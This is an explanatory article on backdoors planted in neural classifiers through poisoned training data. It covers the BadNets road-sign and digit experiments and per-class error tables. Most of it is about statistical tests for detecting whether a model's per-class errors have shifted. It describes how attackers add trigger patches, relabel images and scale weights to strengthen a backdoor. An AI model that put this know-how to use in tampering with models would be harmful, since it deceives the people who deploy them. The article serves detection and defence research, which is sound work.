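# Per-class error asymmetry as a sign of backdoors in neural classifiers

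## Backdoors, confusion matrices and what an average hides

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label, or class, from a fixed list. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) uses the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals whose classes are the ten digits. A neural classifier uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. For each new input, the network computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score.

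A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a detector of American road signs that recognised stop signs normally but usually labelled them as speed limits when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. "Stop" is the source class, the true class of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants them to receive. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Clean data are correctly labelled inputs with no trigger.

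*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) allows an attack to have anything from one source class to every class except the target. However many source classes there are, the attack is asymmetric by design because it moves inputs towards one label. That is why researchers have also looked for asymmetric errors on ordinary inputs.

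### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual recipe needs very little skill. As NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. Training then goes ahead as normal. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the result as a single minimisation:

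$$\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y)\Big)$$

In this sum, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's scores for input $x$, and $L$ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the scores favour the wrong label. The clean images $x$ have their true labels $y$, while the poisoned images $\tilde x$ contain the trigger and have the attacker's label $\tilde y$. The easiest way to make the whole sum small is to learn both the ordinary task and the association between trigger and target class, and a large network has enough capacity to learn both.

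Guo and colleagues distinguish the poisoning ratio, which is the poisoned share of the whole training set, from the class poisoning ratio, which is the poisoned share of the examples with a particular label. If an attacker adds 500 triggered images, all labelled as the target class, to a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, the poisoning ratio is about 1%. The class poisoning ratio is about 9% in the target class and zero in the other nine.

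Attackers most often insert backdoors through the training data, but the review *SoK* (2025) also lists malicious code in the training software and direct changes to the weights.

Label flipping is a different attack that also poisons training data. The attacker changes the labels of one class to another and leaves the images alone. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), for instance, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues relabelled airplanes as birds so that the trained model would be more likely to mistake an airplane for a bird. There is no trigger, so the errors occur on clean images, and anyone with labelled test data can measure them. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues do not count this sort of mislabelling as a backdoor, because the bad behaviour does not depend on a trigger.

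In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compared the two attacks on three simple classifiers, none of them a deep network. They used small samples of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Their label flipping was cruder than Tolpegin's, since they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. With 20% of the MNIST training images flipped, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. With 20% carrying a white square and the label "0", the same classifier kept a clean accuracy of 89.80% and labelled 98.8% of triggered test images as "0". Across all their backdoor runs, the attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. The contrast was not always this sharp. A random forest lost under one point to flipping, and one backdoor on the clothing pictures lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.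 Still, a buyer who checked only clean accuracy would have had no warning of most of these backdoors.

### Reading a confusion matrix

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. A confusion matrix counts how often inputs of each true class receive each predicted label, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The invented counts below are for a road-sign classifier tested on 100 clean images of each of three classes.

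| True class | Labelled "stop" | Labelled "speed limit" | Labelled "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 76 | 21 | 3 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 97 | 2 |
| Warning | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. They add up to 270 out of 300, so the accuracy is 90%.

Each row of the confusion matrix gives a class's recall, the share of its inputs that the model labels correctly. Recall is 76% for stop signs and 97% for each of the other classes. Each column gives a label's precision, the share of its uses that are correct. The model used the label "speed limit" 120 times and was right 97 times, for a precision of 81%.

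*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) counts errors slightly differently. Its source-focused error for a class is the share of all test inputs that belong to that class and get another label. For stop signs that is 24 out of 300, or 8%. This is lower than the 24% of stop signs that the model misses, because stop signs make up only a third of the test. The target-focused error is the share of all test inputs that wrongly get a particular label, which for "speed limit" is 23 out of 300, or 7.7%. These definitions are convenient because the source-focused errors of all the classes add up to the total error rate, here 10%, and so do the target-focused errors.

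Now take a second model that gets 90 of each class right and spreads its mistakes evenly, five to each remaining cell. Its accuracy is also 90%. Its recall for stop signs is 90% instead of 76%, and its source-focused and target-focused errors are 3.3% for every class. A user who looked only at accuracy could not tell the two models apart, although one of them misses more than twice as many stop signs. (An honestly trained network could have either matrix.)

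Reporting several averages, the usual remedy, does not help much. A common one is macro-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, averaged over the classes. It is 0.900 for the even model and 0.899 for the lopsided one. Khan and Abusager found that macro-F1 fell along with accuracy under label flipping, and concluded that the damage was broad, not confined to a few classes. They are probably right, given how they chose the wrong labels, but the parallel fall is not enough to establish this when classes are roughly equal in size.

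Accuracy is the average of the class recalls, each weighted by how common its class is. With $K$ equally common classes, every weight is $1/K$, so if recall falls by $d$ points in one class and stays the same in the others, accuracy falls by $d/K$ points. A 6-point fall in one class's recall therefore lowers accuracy by 0.6 points with 10 classes and by 0.06 points with 100, which is six extra mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. Source-focused error shrinks by the same factor, so a threshold that suits 10 classes is far too coarse for 100.

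The same formula shows how large a drop in one class an attacker could hide behind a small drop in overall accuracy. On a 100-class problem, a user who will overlook a half-point loss of overall accuracy will also overlook a 50-point loss in one class. In Khan and Abusager's MNIST runs, the largest loss of clean accuracy under a backdoor was 1.15 points, which could reflect a loss of about 11 points on a single digit. They published no per-class figures, so their results don't show whether it did. These calculations assume that accuracy on the other classes stays the same. In the invented matrix, accuracy is 14 points lower on stop signs than under the even model and 7 points higher on each of the other two classes, so the average is unchanged.

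### Where an asymmetry can show, and who can see it

The simplest sign to look for is unevenness on clean data, either poor recall on one class or one label that the model predicts too often. Anyone who can run the model on labelled images can fill in the confusion matrix, but it is hard to decide how much unevenness is suspicious, because some classes are harder than others in any model. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data as a baseline. It studies object detectors, which find and label multiple objects in one image, and compares how often a detector predicts each class on clean images with how often that class occurred in training. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the training frequencies, a small set of clean images, and the detector's raw candidate predictions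 from before it discards duplicates, which the user of a finished product may never see.

A change in per-class errors between two versions of a model can also be evidence of a backdoor. Checking for one requires labelled data and a reference model believed to be clean. Natural difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison, since a class that was hard for the old version is normally hard for the new one. Andreina and colleagues apply the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model together and each round produces a new version. They expect honest updates to leave per-class error rates roughly unchanged, and a fresh backdoor to raise the rate for one or a few classes. Someone who downloads a single model has no earlier version to compare it with. If the earlier version was already backdoored, the comparison may show nothing.

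An investigator can find the last kind of asymmetry by artificially altering clean images and measuring how small a change is enough to push them into each class. This asymmetry can exist even if the model makes no mistakes on real images. For every pair of classes, Xiang and colleagues search for the smallest single alteration that sends most images of one class into the other. They hypothesize that the attacked pair needs a much smaller alteration than the rest. *Neural Cleanse* gives a geometric explanation. A trigger that works on any input moves every image into the target class, so the smallest alteration that does this can be no larger than the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes the same effect as a shift of the target class's boundary towards the clean data. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision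 Transformers* (2026), earlier work had also found that when small artificial changes make a backdoored model misclassify clean images, a disproportionate share of the wrong labels are the target class.

This kind of probing needs the model's weights, because the search follows gradients (the direction in which each pixel should change to raise a given score). It also needs some clean examples, but not the training set or an older version of the model. It can succeed where a confusion matrix is useless, because a boundary can move closer to the stop signs without crossing any of them, which leaves recall for stop signs unchanged.

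### Why would any trace remain?

Attackers have good reasons to preserve clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that a drop could make the classifier useless or give the attack away, and NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard metrics. Gu and colleagues published per-class error tables for their backdoored networks. They also describe a scenario in which a customer outsources training and accepts the returned model if its accuracy on held-out images reaches a set threshold. The attacker designs the backdoor to pass that check, so why would the per-class errors show any sign of it?

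One reason is that the check constrains only the average, so the recalls of individual classes can change as long as their average doesn't. The training loss is also a sum over examples, and no term in it penalizes changes in per-class error rates. The poisoned examples all carry one label, as the 1% and 9% above illustrate, so it would be a little surprising if the boundaries around that class did not change.

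The other reason is that the attacker in *BadNets* never has the customer's held-out images. Andreina and colleagues base their defence on the same limitation. They argue that a backdoor is likely to shift the errors of one or a few classes as a side effect, unless the attacker has tuned it to preserve performance on the data the defender will use. In federated learning, this tuning is hard because those data are spread over many participants and differ between them. But the argument is only about likelihood, and it weakens as the attacker's data come to resemble the defender's, because the attacker can also use a confusion matrix to check for such shifts.

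Early evidence showed that a skew in a model's errors does not always reveal a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, before settling on their own method, Wang and colleagues checked whether wrong predictions were skewed towards the target label. This check consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier.

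## BadNets: the per-class errors of the first backdoored networks

In 2017, a company that lacked the computers to train a neural network could pay a cloud provider to do it. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could abuse that arrangement. The customer sends the provider the network's design and a training set, and gets back the weights. The customer accepts the weights if their accuracy meets a threshold, which might come from a contract or from the accuracy of a simpler in-house model. The provider can add images, change labels, adjust the training settings or even write in weights by hand, but can't change the design, because the customer would notice the extra parts.

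Under these rules, Gu and colleagues backdoored networks that classify digits and road signs. Their per-class tables also include results for an honestly trained network, so readers can compare it with the backdoored ones, which the customer in their scenario never does.

### Digits

The digit classifier was a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST when honestly trained. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. Gu and colleagues added triggered, relabelled copies of some training images and retrained the network. In their "all-to-all" attack a triggered 0 should come out as a 1, a triggered 1 as a 2, and so on. The backdoored network gave more than 99% of triggered images the label the attacker wanted. Its error rates on clean images, in per cent, were these:

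| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Backdoored | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The error rate rose for three digits, fell for four and stayed the same for three. The largest changes were 0.2 percentage points, an increase for the digit 4 and a decrease for 9. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so 0.2 points is about two images, which could easily be chance.

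An all-to-all attack gives no reason to expect asymmetry, though, because it uses every digit once as a source class and once as a target class. Gu and colleagues also trained 90 networks with a single source and a single target, one for every ordered pair of digits. A skew would be more likely in these networks, but Gu and colleagues published only the overall clean error, which ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% in the 2019 journal version, against 0.5% for the honest network. At worst, that is about 17 extra mistakes in 10,000 test images. If all 17 fell on one digit, that digit's error rate would rise by about 1.7 points, which is more than the honest network's error rate on any digit. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

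In 2017 Gu and colleagues concluded from the digit results that validation testing alone is not sufficient to detect the attack. In the 2019 version, they made the stronger claim that validation testing cannot detect it, because the validation set contains only clean images. The digit results fit this claim, but the road-sign results fit it less well.

### Stop signs and speed limits

For the road signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, and 8,612 American images. The detector finds each sign and labels it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. The researchers made three backdoored detectors, each with its own trigger pasted onto the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. In all three, the source class was "stop" and the target class was "speed limit". The accuracies below are percentages, and all the rows except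 the last are for clean images.

| | Honest | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (source class) | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit (target class) | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

A buyer who required an average accuracy of at least 87% would accept all three backdoored detectors, and raising the threshold to 89% would exclude only the one with the bomb trigger. The detector with the flower trigger has a higher average accuracy than the one without a backdoor, so a buyer choosing between those two on average accuracy alone would pick the backdoored detector.

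The backdoors raised errors most on speed-limit signs. The detector without a backdoor gets 11.7% of clean speed-limit signs wrong, compared with 15.3% for the flower backdoor, 17.1% for the yellow square and 23.7% for the bomb, about twice the original rate. Accuracy on clean stop signs, the class under attack, fell by at most 1.9 points, and accuracy on warning signs rose with all three backdoors.

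This is hard to see in the averages partly because speed limits, the target class, seem to have the smallest weight. Weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed limits and 47% for warnings reproduce all four averages to within a tenth of a point, so speed limits were probably the rarest signs in the test. In the flower detector, the 3.6-point loss on speed limits lowers the average by about 0.8 points, and the 2.1-point gain on warnings raises it by about 1.0. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) call this cross-class compensation in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. An unweighted mean of the three classes would have fallen by 0.4 points instead of rising by 0.2.

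Gu and colleagues remark that the backdoored detectors have average accuracies comparable to the honest detector's and would therefore pass validation. They don't discuss the speed-limit row. Their conclusion holds for a customer who checks only the average, but it is too strong for one who can compare each class with an honest network, because the target class lost accuracy in all three backdoored detectors. However, a customer who outsources training usually has no honest network, and the flower detector's 84.7% on speed limits would not look suspicious by itself.

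Gu and colleagues published no confusion matrix for the signs either. When the detector no longer recognized a speed-limit sign, it may have labeled it a stop sign or a warning sign, or missed it altogether.

### Why the target class may have suffered

It is a little surprising that recall fell for real speed-limit signs in clean images. This backdoor makes the detector label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, so one might expect it to overuse that label on clean images too. Overuse would lower the label's precision but, if anything, raise its recall. Gu and colleagues offer no explanation for the drop, so the explanations below are interpretation.

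The detector may learn to treat the trigger as part of what makes a sign a speed limit, and so give lower speed-limit scores to signs without it. Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme version of this in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*. They set the blue value of one fixed pixel to zero in every training image of a single class, such as airplanes, and left all the labels correct. They altered the validation images of that class in the same way, and accuracy in training and validation looked normal. They then tested the networks on unaltered airplanes, expecting misclassifications. Guo and colleagues say the attack's main drawback is that the network treats the trigger as necessary for the class, so it fails on clean images of that class.

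The road-sign detectors can't have gone that far, because their training data still included ordinary speed-limit signs. The effect also seems to weaken when fewer images carry the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Barni and others that altered only 20% or 30% of the target class's images, with a negligible loss on clean data.

Attempts to remove backdoors give some further support. Song and colleagues compared networks before and after repair, meaning changes intended to disable a backdoor in a finished network. One network had a BadNets-style backdoor and classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A repair that switches off suspicious neurons lowered its overall clean accuracy by 1.91 points and its accuracy on the target class by 52 points, perhaps because the same neurons served both the trigger and the real members of that class. However, in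 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method they studied, the target class was never the worst affected.

Another possible cause is conflicting training examples. A triggered stop sign differs from an ordinary one only by its sticker, yet it is labeled as a speed limit in the training data. Learning to keep clean stop signs out of the speed-limit class may make the detector less likely to classify any clean sign as a speed limit, which would cause it to miss borderline speed-limit signs.

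Speed limits may instead have been the most fragile class, whatever the attacker's target. Gu and colleagues also trained a detector to give signs with the yellow square a random wrong label, so that no single class was the target. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 83.2%, a loss of 5.1 points, compared with 5.4 points for the same sticker when "speed limit" was the only target. The yellow square also lowered the honest detector's accuracy on speed-limit signs to 72.6%, while that detector still classified 81.3% of stickered stop signs and 87.2% of stickered warning signs correctly.

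The random attack doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy on clean warning signs also fell, from 91.0% to 87.1%. Warnings had improved under all three of the earlier attacks, in which they were neither source nor target. In the random attack they were both, so the drop is some evidence that being involved in an attack does hurt a class. (For stop signs the published figures show no change, 87.8% in both detectors. But the honest figure is 89.7% in the other table, and only 89.7% fits the published average of 90.0%, so the 87.8% is probably a copying slip and stop signs lost 1.9 points.)

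The three detectors can't separate these explanations because they shared a target class, a source class, a dataset and a design, and differed only in the sticker. If the speed-limit class easily lost accuracy, all three would show a loss there even if the target had nothing to do with it. A better test would make "warning" the target class, and would also train several detectors without a backdoor to see how much the speed-limit figure varies among them. Gu and colleagues published neither comparison. I would treat the speed-limit losses as a good reason to check the target class in other models, but not yet as evidence of a general rule.

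### Swedish signs

In a second scenario, the customer downloads a ready-made network and adapts it to a related task. Gu and colleagues started from a backdoored American detector, kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. They did the same with an honest American detector. The Swedish signs fall into five categories, and the attacker only wanted wrong answers when the trigger was present, so no Swedish class was the target. These are the accuracies on clean signs, in per cent:

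| Class | From the honest detector | From the backdoored detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | +4.5 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | +13.7 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | −3.9 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | −4.6 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | +2.1 |
| Average | 72.7 | 74.9 | +2.2 |

The customer would again have preferred the backdoored version, but its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the version built from the clean detector.

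The uneven changes make the American results harder to interpret. Prohibitory and warning signs lost about as much accuracy as American speed limits did with the flower or yellow-square backdoor, and mandatory signs gained more than speed limits lost with the bomb backdoor, though nobody had targeted any of these classes. Some of the change may come from retraining three layers from scratch, which would shift the per-class figures even between two clean networks. An inspector comparing the two columns would see that something had changed, but couldn't identify an attacker's target from the changes.

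Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed the neurons most responsive to the trigger. A tenfold increase cut accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 49.7% and left clean accuracy at 71.3%, 1.4 points below the version without a backdoor. A hundredfold increase cut the two figures to 30.8% and 59.4%. They published only averages for these versions, so it is unclear which classes lost accuracy as the backdoor got stronger.

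### Later measurements by class

Per-class tables like these are still uncommon. Song and colleagues note that papers on repairing backdoored networks commonly report clean performance as one overall figure. Later claims that a backdoor preserves clean performance therefore often give little information about individual classes.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) gives a recent example from systems in which software controls physical equipment. Jean and Kuniyilh simulated voltage faults on a standard model of an electricity distribution network and trained a classifier to recognise them. The classifier compares a snapshot of the grid with written descriptions of possible conditions and picks the closest. A second neural network generates the trigger, a small change to the grid data. In the main attack the target class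 is "no fault", so a fault with the trigger added raises no alarm.

On clean data, accuracy fell from 0.87 in the honest model to 0.84 in the backdoored one, and precision, recall and F1 each fell from 0.88 to 0.84. These figures are averages over runs with different target classes and amounts of poisoning. Jean and Kuniyilh also plotted F1 for each class and found that it stayed consistent for "no fault" as they poisoned more of the training data. But the plot compares only backdoored models, and they gave no per-class figures for the honest model, so F1 for "no fault" could be steady at a level below the honest model's. If the three conditions (normal, overvoltage and voltage drop) were equally common, the 3-point fall in accuracy could come from a 9-point fall in just one of them.

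*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) provides better evidence that a target class can go unharmed, because it reports that class's accuracy on clean images for networks with and without the backdoor. The attack adds a faint trigger to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs, and leaves their labels correct. Across three network designs, the attack success rate was between 90% and 93%. Accuracy on the target class fell from 94% to 93%, from 92% to 91% and from 95% to 93%. Overall accuracy also fell by one or two points, so the target class did no worse than the rest. With 2% of the images poisoned, one of these designs lost two points on the target class and nothing overall, but the figures are rounded to whole points and two points is only about 20 test images. The attack differs from BadNets in both its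 trigger and its labels, so it can't explain what happened to the speed-limit signs, but it does show that a working backdoor need not lower the target class's accuracy by anything like 5 or 12 points.

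## Testing whether one class's errors have really changed

Two networks without backdoors could easily differ in their error rates on a class by as much as the two digit-recognition networks in *BadNets* did. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two models have the same error rate on a class, and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 significant. The choice of test depends mainly on whether the two models labelled the same images.

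### Separate test images

Suppose a supplier publishes per-class results for an older, trusted network, and a customer tests the new network on the customer's own photographs. For one class, the first model labels a share $\hat p_1$ of $n_1$ images correctly, and the second a share $\hat p_2$ of $n_2$. The null hypothesis of the two-proportion z-test is that both models have the same true recall. With $\hat p$ for the share correct in the two samples combined, the statistic is

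$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, $z$ roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 have p-values below 0.05. The test needs only the number of images and the number correct for each model, both of which can be found from one row of its confusion matrix.

When Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 airplanes as birds, for example, airplane recall fell by an average of 6.28 points. Recall averaged 82.45% in runs where no attacker took part in the last round of training, which is a reasonable stand-in for the honest level. If these averages came from one pair of models, their recalls would be 82.45% and 76.17%, for a combined recall of 79.31%. With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2\times0.7931\times0.2069/1000}=0.0181$.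 That gives $z=0.0628/0.0181\approx3.5$ and p about 0.0005.

The normal approximation breaks down when errors are rare. In Gu and colleagues' digit table, the error rate for the digit 4 doubled, from 0.20% to 0.40%. MNIST has 982 test images of a 4, so the honest network made 2 errors and the backdoored one made 4. Fisher's exact test has the same null hypothesis as the z-test and needs the same counts, but it works for numbers this small. It takes the total number of errors $e$ as given and computes the probability that $x$ of them fall to the first model:

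$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{n_1}{x}\binom{n_2}{e-x}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{e}}$$

The p-value is the sum of $P(x)$ over every split no more probable than the observed one. For 2 errors against 4 it is 0.69, so the doubling is no evidence of a real change. With six errors in total, only a split of 0 and 6 would have given a p-value below 0.05.

### The same images

Researchers usually run both models on one test set, as Gu and colleagues did. They can then compare the models image by image. For a given class, let $b$ be the number of images that only the suspect model gets wrong, and $c$ the number that only the reference model gets wrong. The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the statistic is

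$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above 3.84 have p-values below 0.05. Many analysts first subtract 1 from the absolute difference between $b$ and $c$, which improves the approximation. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this. When $b$ and $c$ are small, computing the p-value exactly is safer. The exact p-value is the chance that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$.

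*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) shows why it matters which images each classifier gets right. Two classifiers have accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% on the same 10,000 images. If only the first is right on 11 images and only the second is right on 1, McNemar's test gives p = 0.004. If the counts are 25 and 15, the accuracies are the same but p = 0.11. The z-test gives p = 0.23 in both cases because it uses only the accuracies.

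Gu and colleagues didn't publish which 4s each network got wrong, but the difference in errors is not statistically significant whichever they were. If the clean network's two errors and the backdoored network's four were all on different images, the exact p-value is 0.69. If the backdoored network repeated both of the clean network's errors and added two, the p-value is 0.5, the lowest these totals allow.

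For the airplanes, $b-c$ is about 63. If the two networks' errors were independent, the networks would disagree about roughly 330 of the 1,000 images, and McNemar's statistic would be about 12, the square of the $z$ above. But some images are hard for almost any network, so two networks usually share many of their errors. If shared errors reduced the disagreements to 150, the statistic would be about 26. Testing both models on the same images therefore makes a real change easier to detect, and it only requires keeping the individual predictions.

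### Changes in which labels a model uses

The tests so far require someone to have labelled the images correctly. An inspector with plenty of photographs and nobody to label them can still compare how two models label them. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images that the reference model labels $i$ and the suspect labels $j$. The reference uses label $i$ a total of $n_{i+}$ times, and the suspect uses it $n_{+i}$ times. The null hypothesis of the Stuart–Maxwell test is that the two models use every label equally often. Its statistic is

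$$\chi^2=d^{\top}V^{-1}d,\qquad d_i=n_{i+}-n_{+i}$$

where $V_{ii}=n_{i+}+n_{+i}-2n_{ii}$ and $V_{ij}=-(n_{ij}+n_{ji})$. The calculation leaves out one of the $K$ classes, because the differences add up to zero, so the statistic has $K-1$ degrees of freedom. (The degrees of freedom are the number of independent differences a statistic combines. The more there are, the larger the statistic must be to count as significant.) With two classes, the formula reduces to McNemar's.

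Machado, Ruiz and Abraham (2019), in *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis*, used this test because few Portuguese texts have human labels. They had two programs each label the same 2,233 book reviews as positive, negative or neutral. One labelled 1,695 reviews positive and the other 665. The test statistic was 1,001 with 2 degrees of freedom, far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

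Bowker's test uses the same table but compares the flows between each pair of labels. Its null hypothesis is that changes from $i$ to $j$ are as common as changes from $j$ to $i$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

Bowker's test of symmetry has $K(K-1)/2$ degrees of freedom for $K$ classes. On Machado and colleagues' three-class table, the statistic is about 1,005 with 3 degrees of freedom. Nearly all of that comes from the 1,009 reviews that went from "positive" to "neutral", compared with 24 that went the other way.

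Bowker's test can detect a large change that the Stuart–Maxwell test misses entirely. Suppose a suspect model moves 30 images from class A to B, 30 from B to C and 30 from C to A. Every label total stays the same, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero, while Bowker's is 90. An all-to-all backdoor that slightly affected clean images could produce this pattern.

Bowker's test is weak at detecting the more usual attack, which has one source class and one target class. Suppose there are ten classes, and 20 images move from source to target and 2 move back, while the other 44 pairs differ only by chance. The attacked pair adds 14.7 to the statistic and each of the others adds about 1. The total is around 59, below the 5% threshold of 62 for 45 degrees of freedom, so an inspector who ran only the overall test would probably miss the attack. Testing the attacked pair alone gives a p-value of about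 0.0001.

### Why the comparison needs a reference model

Someone with a single model and no reference might try a simpler null hypothesis, that every class has the same error rate. If class $i$ has $n_i$ images and $e_i$ errors, and $\bar e$ is the overall error rate, the chi-squared statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(e_i-n_i\bar e)^2}{n_i\,\bar e(1-\bar e)}$$

with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. One confusion matrix supplies all the numbers.

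For the honest digit network in *BadNets*, the test statistic is 21.1 with 9 degrees of freedom (p about 0.01). The test rejects this network, mainly because the network made 12 errors on the digit 9 and only 1 on the digit 0. For the backdoored network, the statistic is about 13 (p about 0.15), so the test does not reject it.

The null hypothesis is false for practically every classifier because some classes are harder than others, so more data only makes the rejection more certain. If the honest network had the same error rates on ten times as many images, the statistic would be 211. The Stuart–Maxwell and Bowker tests fail in the same way if an inspector applies them to one confusion matrix, with the true labels in place of a reference model's. On the invented road-sign matrix with 21 stop signs labelled "speed limit", they give 18.9 and 19.2, both with p below 0.001, but an honest network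 could have produced that matrix. A reference model avoids this problem because the inspector can compare the two models' errors on the same class, such as 9s.

### Ten classes are ten chances to be wrong

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If an inspector runs ten independent tests, one per class, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 100 classes it is over 99%. If an inspector looks through a table, notices that the digit 4 got worse and then tests only that digit, they have in effect run ten tests.

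The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests or, equivalently, divides the threshold by that number. The p-value for airplanes rises from 0.0005 to about 0.005, which is still significant. Testing every off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix requires a stricter threshold. Ten classes have $K(K-1)=90$ such cells, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00056. With 100 classes there are 9,900 cells, and the threshold is about 0.000005.

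Raschka describes a common alternative in which researchers run one overall test and look for particular differences only if that test is significant. This is risky for detecting backdoors, as the example with Bowker's test shows, because a backdoor may affect only one of the 45 pairs. Testing individual classes or pairs, with a correction for multiple tests, suits the problem better. In the same example, the attacked pair's p-value is still about 0.005 after a Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 45. Raschka also quotes Thomas Perneger's warning that the Bonferroni correction reduces false positives but causes more real differences to be missed.

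That price determines how many test images an inspector needs. Suppose the true recall falls by $d$, and each model labels $n$ images of the class. The standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two recalls. With ten classes the corrected level is 0.005, so the measured difference must exceed 2.807 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true fall must be another 0.842 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean. Setting $d$ equal to the sum and solving for $n$ gives

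$$n=\frac{(2.807+0.842)^2\;2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

Detecting the 6.28-point fall in airplane recall requires $13.3\times0.328/0.0628^2$, or about 1,100 airplane images. With CIFAR-10's 1,000 airplane test images, such a fall would be detected about three times out of four. Detecting a 1-point fall from the same starting recall requires $13.3\times0.296/0.01^2$, or about 39,000 airplane images. Very few test sets have that many images of one class, so most published one-point changes in a single class aren't evidence for or against a backdoor.

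Testing both models on the same images reduces the sample sizes needed. If the two models disagree on 15% of the class's images, 0.15 roughly replaces $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the requirements drop to about 500 and 20,000 images. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images for each of its 100 classes. With separate samples and a starting recall of 82%, a class's recall would have to fall by about 28 percentage points for the corrected z-test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

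### Honest retraining also moves the errors

All these p-values allow for only one kind of luck, the choice of test images. As *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out, training is random too. A network starts from random weights and goes through its examples in random order, so two honest runs end with different networks. If true recall on a class varies between honest runs with standard deviation $\tau$, the difference between two of them has variance

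$$\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}+2\tau^2$$

on separate samples, and the z-test includes only the first term.

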